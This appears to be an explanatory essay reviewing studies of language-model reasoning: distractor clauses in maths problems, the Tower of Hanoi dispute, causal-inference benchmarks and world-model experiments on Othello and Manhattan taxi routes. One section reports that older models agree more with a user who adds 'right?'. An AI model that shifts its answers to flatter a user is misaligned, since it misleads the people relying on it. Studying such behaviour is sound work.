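A last set of problems included a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. The smaller ones still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

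| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Of all the changes, the irrelevant clause lowered the stronger models' scores by far the most, and putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt didn't help most of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. In that data, the numbers in a problem are usually needed to solve it.

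### How much of the drop was real

The scores for new names and numbers only weakly support such a broad conclusion, as Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). If a model solves 80% of such problems, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so chance alone will often put the score anywhere from 72% to 88%. By their test, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did better. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of a decline.

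The new problems also had larger numbers. The template for the toy problem draws a total between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original total of 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that, on this problem, addition errors caused by the larger numbers would lower the score of the small model Phi-3.5-mini by 4.5 points. The model's score on the whole test fell by 5.9 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the names are, so it is wrong to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. They conceded that the drops aren't significant under their critics' assumptions. I think the two sides are partly answering different questions, though Mirzadeh and colleagues identify a real inconsistency.

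The models' scores varied across the 50 sets, so they must have solved some versions of a problem and failed others. Arithmetic errors may explain part of that variation, but they are a poor explanation when only a name has changed.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the averages in a larger reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and allowed for some problems being harder than others. Eight models' scores changed significantly, but four of those changes were no longer significant after accounting for the larger numbers in the altered problems. With only 100 original problems, though, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected.

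They then gave the eight models four other prompts, two of which asked for a short program instead of a worked answer. For five models, the drop was not significant with any of the four prompts. One model, phi-2, had trouble with the new versions when it did the sums itself but not when it wrote a program, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic. All of these models are small and old by now.

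### Is the clause really irrelevant?

None of this explains away the kiwis. Ivanova and colleagues found that the irrelevant clause significantly lowered the score of every model.

Another objection is that the clause may not be irrelevant. People seldom mention without a reason that five kiwis are small, so a reader might guess that those five shouldn't be counted. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On these, accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and classified only 117 of them as irrelevant. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

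Some of the rejected clauses clearly mattered, such as one stating that three of a basketball player's shots turned out to be worth two points rather than three. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause about how much the same bags had weighed last season, which most people would ignore. A language model may tend to approve the clauses that language models can easily ignore, which would make the drop disappear whether or not the rejected clauses were ambiguous. A second AI checker approved 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

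Ambiguity also doesn't account for every mistake in the original test. One problem is to find what Liam should pay now for school supplies, and it includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The supplies cost $291 at current prices, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The same Apple group started a bigger argument in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one.

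To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, this gives

*M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1

or 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, almost always solved the puzzle with five disks. From about eight disks, the accuracy of the reasoning models collapsed towards zero. As the puzzles approached that point, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for much longer ones. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

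*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that such tests don't distinguish "reasoning from typing", because a model had to list every move within an output limit of 64,000 tokens. This objection holds for the largest puzzles. At roughly ten tokens per move, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens for one full list, and the prompt also told models to write out full lists while thinking. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than twelve disks from their revised version. But the limit can't explain the failures with eight disks, where a full list needs only about 2,500 tokens and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255.

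Another reply was that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves in a row 73% of the time but 255 moves only 8% of the time, so a collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the model has reached a limit. Shojaee and colleagues answered that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token. That doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness. Their other data are stronger evidence against the reply. A first mistake around move 40 implies an error rate of about 2.5% per move, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude almost always solved it, so the error rate must have risen with the number of disks.

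The critics were plainly right about another puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original paper counted the models as wrong for not solving it. The revised version leaves those cases out. However, the models also mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of it in training. Failure on a short, solvable puzzle is better evidence of a weakness than failure to write out a long list of disk moves.

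Critics also argued that a model should be allowed to answer with a program that prints the moves. Shojaee and colleagues rejected this, comparing it to using software in an exam on integration by hand. Their restriction is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model can carry out many steps itself, and a program for the Tower of Hanoi could come straight from a textbook. But supplying the method didn't help, so the difficulty seems to lie in carrying out the steps. A program would do that for the model, so there is no reason to forbid one when the aim is just to solve the puzzle.

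The shorter chains of thought are harder to interpret. The critics took them as a sign that models are somewhat aware of their output limits, but Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite evidence that the length of a chain of thought often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it needs. All the models in the dispute date from early 2025 or before.

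### Proofs of open problems

Since then, AI systems have solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and they stress novelty to exclude memorized solutions. A proof nobody had found before meets that definition. Its individual steps may be familiar, but so are most of the steps in human proofs. The claim that language models can only reproduce reasoning from their training data is therefore false of the best current systems, though it may have been true of the models of 2024.

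A system can find such a proof and still be unreliable on easy questions, because researchers need only one successful attempt. If a system finds a proof in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A program that checks every step can discard the failures. But someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one unchecked answer. A theorem also states exactly what must be proved, whereas the reader of the kiwi problem has to decide whether the small kiwis count.

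### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Recent models still change their answers when the wording changes slightly. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 45 models 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each model had to answer yes or no to a neutral question and to the same claim with a word added, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" Parikh tested both options in each pair, so a preference for one option couldn't produce the effect.

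Adding "right?" changed agreement by as much as 32 percentage points in either direction, depending on the model. It tended to make older models agree more and newer ones agree less. The effect went from +4 points to −28 in the GPT family and from +7 to −32 in the Claude family. Newer models are thus less likely to flatter a user who wants agreement, but their answers still depend on a word that has no bearing on which name is better.

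With "maybe?" instead, all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. Their answers are less clearly inconsistent here, since "maybe" weakens the claim and makes it easier to accept. Parikh switched reasoning off wherever a model allowed it, so the results may not hold when it is on.

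## Telling causes from correlations

A small change in the wording of a question about causes should often change the answer. When a barometer falls, rain becomes more likely, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring rain. Low air pressure both lowers the needle and brings rain, so the needle's fall and the rain are correlated even though neither causes the other.

### Pearl's three levels

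The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels:

- Association concerns what goes with what. *P*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of *Y* in cases where *X* happens, such as rain on days when the barometer falls.
- Intervention concerns what follows from an action. *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) is the probability of *Y* if someone makes *X* happen, such as rain after someone pushes the needle down.
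- A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case that has already turned out one way. If it rained yesterday after the barometer fell, would it also have rained if someone had held the needle still?

Answering questions on the second level usually requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An intervention sets *X* to a fixed value, which removes the arrows into *X* and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Pushing a barometer's needle removes the arrow from air pressure to the needle, so the chance of rain doesn't change.

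### Which kidney-stone treatment is better?

A 1986 study by Charig and colleagues compared open surgery for kidney stones (treatment A) with removing the stone through a small puncture (treatment B).

| | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

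Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large stones. B still did better overall because doctors used A mostly for large stones, which are harder to cure with either treatment.

The bottom row gives the association: *P*(cure | A) is 78% and *P*(cure | B) is 83%. To estimate what would happen if every patient had the same treatment, one weights the cure rate for each stone size by that size's share of all 700 patients. There were 357 patients with small stones and 343 with large ones:

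*P*(cure | do(A)) = 357/700 × 81/87 + 343/700 × 192/263 ≈ 83%

*P*(cure | do(B)) = 357/700 × 234/270 + 343/700 × 55/80 ≈ 78%

So A is the better treatment, provided that stone size is the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

The table doesn't show whether that condition holds. Suppose doctors had assigned the treatments by tossing a coin, and the two rows separated patients with low and high blood pressure a week after treatment. The numbers could be the same, but the overall rates would be the right ones to compare, because a treatment might work partly by changing blood pressure.

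The adjusted rates still leave counterfactual questions open, such as whether A would have worked for a particular patient when B failed. Perhaps A cures everyone whom B cures, plus another 5% of patients. Or perhaps A cures all of the 22% whom B doesn't cure, but fails to cure 17% whom B would. Both possibilities fit cure rates of 83% for A and 78% for B, so the chance that A would have worked for this patient could be anywhere from about a quarter to 100%.

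The example involves three abilities that people often group together as "causal reasoning": knowing a causal fact, such as that large stones are harder to cure; calculating the effect of a treatment from a supplied graph and numbers; and working out the graph itself from data. Researchers have tested language models on each of them, with very different results.

### Recalling known causes

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a set of 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. Statistical methods try to infer the cause in each pair from measurements. GPT-4 was given only the variables' names and picked the correct cause about 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method.

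Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, objected that this score doesn't show that GPT-4 understands causes. GPT-4 never used the measurements, and the people who compiled the pairs don't guarantee that all the answers are right. One pair consists of the protein content of cows' milk and the week the milk was tested. A model can get that pair right without knowing anything about cows, because protein content can't affect the date.

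Recall is still useful. An analyst who adjusts for stone size must first know that it affects the choice of treatment, and that knowledge comes from medicine, not from the table.

Recalling a whole graph was harder for the models of 2023. Zečević and colleagues asked four models about every pair of variables in six small causal graphs, using five wordings. The graph from the kidney-stone study had only three variables, but GPT-4's version needed 2.8 corrections on average. GPT-3's graphs could change considerably with the wording.

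### Calculating from a given graph

GPT-3 also had trouble using causal information in its prompt. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) gave it tasks that psychologists use to study people. It matched or beat people on many, but it failed a causal task in which the right prediction depended on whether someone had only observed a factor or had changed it.

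The best-known large test of this ability is CLadder, which a team led by Zhijing Jin released in 2023. A program picks a small causal graph, describes it in words, adds some probabilities and generates a yes-or-no question from one of Pearl's levels. For the kidney stones, the description would include the cure rates and the fact that stone size affects both treatment and recovery, and the question would be whether treatment A makes recovery more likely. Because the program can generate new questions, a model can't rely on memorized answers.

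It might still learn how the program works. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested language models alongside a random forest, a simple statistical classifier. The random forest trained on CLadder questions but saw only crude features, such as a question's length, some of its probabilities, and whether it asked about "more" or "less". The last column covers one type of question, in which every cause always produces its effect.

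| | All questions | Counterfactuals without chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |

The random forest beat GPT-5.5 without reasoning because CLadder's questions contain clues to their answers. Many questions about treatment effects can be answered by checking which of the first two probabilities is larger. In another type, the answer to "does X affect Y?" is always no.

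Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions. Nobody could properly derive the answer without them, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But irrelevant words could matter a lot. GPT-5.2 always got one question right until the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", after which it almost always got the question wrong.

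They conclude that the models most likely saw CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns, which would be the kind of shortcut learning BERT showed. This is plausible because many copies of CLadder are online. Four open models that initially scored 52–64% all scored above 94% after fine-tuning on 16,000 examples.

But the deletions are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who has to answer yes or no without seeing the graph will assume the most natural one and often be right, but they might still use the graph if they had it. The last column of the table also counts against a pure shortcut. On those questions the random forest did no better than guessing, while switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.5's score by 24 points, which is hard to explain if GPT-5.5 was only matching patterns in the wording.

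Clarke and colleagues also tried leading models on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, and every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. They asked for one-word answers, which may have lowered the scores. Their random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the wording of that test contains clues to the answers too. Current reasoning models can probably do many of these calculations, but neither test can establish how reliably.

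### Working out the graph from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests this ability with Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 items. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then makes a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim must be true. The variables are only letters, so there are no facts to recall.

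A simple problem of this kind has three variables, A, B and C, and no hidden ones. A correlates with B, and B correlates with C, but A and C are independent. The task is to decide whether A directly causes B.

There can't be an arrow between A and C, or they would correlate. So there must be one between A and B and another between B and C, which leaves four possible graphs:

- A → B → C. Here A affects C by way of B, so A and C would correlate.
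- A ← B ← C. Here C affects A by way of B, so they would correlate again.
- A ← B → C. Here A and C share a cause, so they would correlate, like the barometer and the rain.
- A → B ← C. Here A and C are separate causes of B, and nothing connects them.

Only the last graph fits, so A does cause B. Similarly, rain and a sprinkler on a timer both make a lawn wet, but the sprinkler comes on whether or not it rains.

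Now suppose that A and C do correlate, but not among cases with the same value of B. The first three graphs all fit this description, but A causes B in only one of them, so the claim no longer follows. Both answers assume that causes don't run in circles and that no two influences cancel out exactly.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test must be true, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true claims to which it answers "yes":

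F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9% and a recall of 47.7%, for an F1 of 29.1%. Tossing a coin for each answer gave an F1 of 20.4%. The best of the 17 models reached 33.4%, and several scored lower than coin tossing.

Fine-tuning raised the best model's score to 94.7%, but the models had evidently learned much more about how Corr2Cause phrases things than about causes. When Jin and colleagues reworded the claims without changing their meaning, that model's score fell to 55.5%. Renaming the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X lowered it to 67.9%, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 85.5% to 47.0%.

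The PC algorithm, a standard procedure, solves these items mechanically. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes the line wherever the two are independent, either outright or once other variables are held fixed. Then it looks for patterns like A → B ← C and fills in any other arrow that can point only one way. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues led five models through these steps one question at a time. All five improved, and the results held up when the researchers reworded the items or renamed the variables.

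Reasoning models did much better than GPT-4 when the steps were all in a single prompt. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports F1 scores of 66.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 64.6% for DeepSeek-R1. Splitting the work over four prompts raised these scores to 83.8% and 79.8%. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports 93.2% for the Chinese model GLM-5.1 with a method that uses interventions as well as correlations. The best group of models scored 81–82% with the same method on larger graphs of 7 to 24 variables.

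In all of these studies, the researchers gave the models the method. The scores are good evidence that newer models can carry out a long causal inference, but not that they would know how to do one without being told.

### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević and colleagues think that better scores wouldn't settle the matter anyway. They argue that language models only repeat causal knowledge that people have written down:

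1. Data from merely watching a system can't settle what an intervention would do, unless one adds causal assumptions. This is a theorem, and the kidney-stone table is an example.
2. A language model learns passively from text and never intervenes in anything.
3. Language models nevertheless answer some causal questions correctly.
4. Text contains causal facts as well as observations. "Temperature falls with altitude" answers a question about an intervention, and a model can learn it as a pattern of words, with no measurements at all.
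5. So when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the answer was in its training data and repeating it lowered the training penalty.

The fourth step explains well how the first and third can both be true. The fifth doesn't follow from the others, since a model might get the answer some other way. Zečević and colleagues call it a conjecture and acknowledge that much of what they would need to prove it is practically impossible to check.

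One of their own experiments fits the conjecture badly. They described short chains of causes between invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg" and asked what caused what. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, but GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 may well have learned from text that causes form chains, but no text lists the effects of a Quab, and applying a general rule to unfamiliar things is more than repetition.

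*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises another objection to the argument. A model may learn passively, but the text it learns from describes many interventions. Scientific papers report experiments, and programmers write about what happened when they changed a line of code. A model that learns from these results is still learning from interventions, even though someone else carried them out. It might also learn from such reports how to experiment, and do so when given the chance.

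To test this, they trained a small neural network to imitate an expert in a simulated world with five variables, A to E. The expert first changed each variable in turn to find out what it affected, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. D never affected E in the training examples, but in the test, changing D was often the best way to raise E. The network found this through its own experiments and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched simple rules based on correlation.

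Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether color, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward, by changing one feature of an object and seeing what happened. In the four worked examples in the prompt, only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could still work out when the third one mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

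These experiments refute the claim that passive training rules out causal learning in principle, but they don't show that language models are good experimenters, because the simulated worlds were tiny, Chinchilla chose from a list of options, and the researchers picked its prompt examples based on how well they worked.

### Invented worlds

If models only repeated memorized causal facts, they should fail in newly invented worlds. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates such worlds automatically, each with a story, a table of data and a hidden causal model. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate based on a subsidy and on how easily water passes through their soil. Both irrigation and the soil affect erosion, but nobody has measured the soil. As in the kidney-stone study without the stone sizes, adjusting for the recorded variables can't isolate the effect of irrigation.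 For some tasks, the correct response is that the question can't be answered from the data.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 96% on the tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got 81%, and GLM 5.3 got 73%. Claude Fable 5.1 got 69%, but safety filters blocked some of its work. Each run had only about 34 such tasks, so small differences could be due to chance. Still, a score of 96% in invented worlds is evidence against the idea that models can only repeat causal facts from their training data.

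Models can still miscalculate when a problem is made more complicated. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) tests models on causes and effects in pictures. When extra constraints were added, GPT-5.5's accuracy in identifying causal relations stayed at 82.3%, but its accuracy in predicting the outcome of an intervention fell from 94.2% to 76.6%. According to *The Illusion of What If* (2026), leading models also still struggle with open-ended counterfactual questions.

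### Choosing what to test

Of the three abilities, models remain weakest at working out an unknown causal structure, especially when they have to decide which evidence to collect. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates this decision from the interpretation of the evidence. In one part of the test, the model gets a specific question, such as whether one variable affects another, and can run simulated experiments to answer it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 answered all 50 basic questions correctly.

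In the other part, the output of a greenhouse, data center or other system has dropped, and the model has to find out why and recommend a fix. It can run 15 experiments on a system with about 25 controls. The names and units are realistic, but the program assigns the role of each control at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses doesn't help. To pass, a model must recover at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes.

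GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of these worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been among the best at answering specific questions, passed in fewer than 4%, as did every open model.

Because the simulator records every experiment, Chen and colleagues could trace where each investigation went wrong. In more than half of the worlds, most of the open models never tried a control that mattered on its own. The strongest models usually tried the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. When a model tried a fix that worked, it almost always recommended it, so models seldom failed by misreading the results.

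The models rarely fixed systems with two independent causes of failure. Astra fixed 6%, Opus 2% and Sol none. Fixing one cause improves the output only partly, so a model has to keep looking for the other.

The software around the model also affects the results. On the harder specific questions, Astra scored 41% when the software split the work into separate stages for planning, analysis and interpretation, but 77% when it worked from a single prompt and could write code. Some apparent failures of causal reasoning may therefore come from a poor fit between the model and the software. That is unlikely to explain why models struggle with problems that have two causes, since even the models that did best in the repair test almost never fixed both.

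## A model that gives taxi directions without a correct map

To repair a greenhouse with 25 controls, a model needs some idea of how the parts affect one another. Researchers call this a world model, an internal representation of how a domain is arranged and changes, which a system can use to answer new questions. A street map is a simple example. Someone who has memorized only one route to the station needs a map to find another when roadworks block a street. In pretraining, language models learn only by predicting text, and researchers disagree about whether that can produce a world model.

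### An octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that predicting text can't teach a model what words mean:

1. The meaning of an expression is the link between its form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, namely what the speaker wants to communicate.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out that link.
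4. So a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it processes.

Bender and Koller support the third step with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows no English but is good at statistics, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with real sticks or bears. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

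The octopus has seen only two people's messages, whereas the web is full of advice about bears. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. Their argument assumes that the octopus can only memorize. If it could work out from the messages how sticks and bears behave, it could answer new messages too, although it still couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects.

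The argument is also limited to systems that learn purely by predicting text. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from text combined with photos or other information about the world. Today's assistants also learn from human ratings and from rewards for correct results, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to them.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, gave the idea its best-known name. A stochastic parrot combines pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. The "causal parrots" of Zečević and colleagues are a later variation.

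Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, defend a version that better fits the fact that models often answer correctly. They argue that language models get around the problem of connecting words to the world by using text whose authors have already made the connection. On this view, the octopus could give good advice about bears if it had read enough text by people who had met bears. But the conclusion is partly built into their framework, which gives people, but not models, a direct route to the world through experience.

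### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

Researchers can test whether prediction produces a world model by choosing a world small enough to check completely. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data contained only lists of squares, such as C4 and H6, with no information about the rules or which squares are neighbors.

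The network's first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

They then trained a probe, a much smaller network, to predict from the first network's internal values whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was right for up to 98.3% of squares, compared with about 74% for a probe trained on the internal values of an untrained network.

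A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. So Li and colleagues changed the network's internal values until the probe classified one disc as the other color, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked just as well on boards that can't occur in a legal game. This is strong evidence that the network used its representation of the board, since it can't have learned from past games which moves are legal in an impossible position.

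In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network labels discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white. Using these labels, an even simpler probe reached 99.6% accuracy. But they also found that late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves before the whole board. By then few squares are empty and many of those are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough.

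*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar finding by Charles Jin at MIT. Jin trained a language model on programs that steer a simulated robot, along with their inputs and outputs, and it learned to keep track of the robot's position and direction. The philosopher Ben Levinstein suggests in the same article that large language models, too, combine partial world models with shallower rules of thumb.

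*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes the Othello results as support for the idea that large language models can function as world models. That is a large generalization from a game on a 64-square board, and even there the results depend on which games the network was trained on.

### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested models on a larger world, the streets of Manhattan. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example contained the start, the destination and a list of directions such as north or east. They trained one model on the shortest routes, a second on the routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third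 on 91 million random routes.

All three models gave valid directions for 96–99% of new trips, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time. Their next turn was almost always legal, and a probe could usually identify the intersection they had reached. The models seemed to have a map by the standards of the Othello experiments.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show why a high share of legal moves proves little. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move over 99% of the time, even though it doesn't track the board.

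A better test has to look further ahead. By a result called the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different situations differ in some sequence of moves that is possible in one but not in the other. That sequence may be long. Two corners might both allow a turn north and differ only three blocks later. Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests, in which a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%:

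- **Same corner.** Two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both, and any difference counts as a failure.
- **Different corners.** Two routes reach different corners. Recall is the share of the shortest continuations possible only from the first corner that the model also accepts only after the first route. Precision is the share of the differences found by the model that are real.

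| Training routes | Same corner | Different corners, precision | Different corners, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The low recall of the first two models may partly reflect what they learned correctly. A model trained only on efficient routes should give a legal but roundabout turn a low probability. But this doesn't explain failures on the same-corner test, because the best way onward from a corner doesn't depend on how one got there. The model trained on random routes, which included many roundabout ones, still failed this test half the time.

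### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by a model's directions by having it write routes for 6,400 random trips. An algorithm started from the real intersections and added a false street only when the directions required one. The map for the model trained on random routes had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and flyovers that don't exist.

The researchers also added random mistakes to correct directions, at the same rate as the model's own mistakes. The map drawn from these directions was much closer to the real one than the model's map, so the model's errors were not just occasional slips. The researchers drew the model's map from its written directions, so it doesn't show what the network contains. Communications of the ACM wrongly describes it as coming from the model's internal state.

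They then tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of trips with valid directions.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

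The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of trips. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

The model with the strange map, however, coped well even when half its turns were detours, so an incoherent map doesn't necessarily make a model fail. Vafa and colleagues point out that this model was also much better at telling corners apart, and its training on wandering routes gave it an advantage.

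They found a similar contrast when they applied their tests to the Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and coped with unexpected moves. Li and colleagues had trained another on championship games, and it did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers changed a move. Expert games cover a narrower range of positions, but that may not be the only reason for the difference, because there were also far fewer of them (about 140,000, including some set aside for testing).

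### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well because it has learned a different description of the world from the one researchers are looking for. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them.

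Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't include the distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

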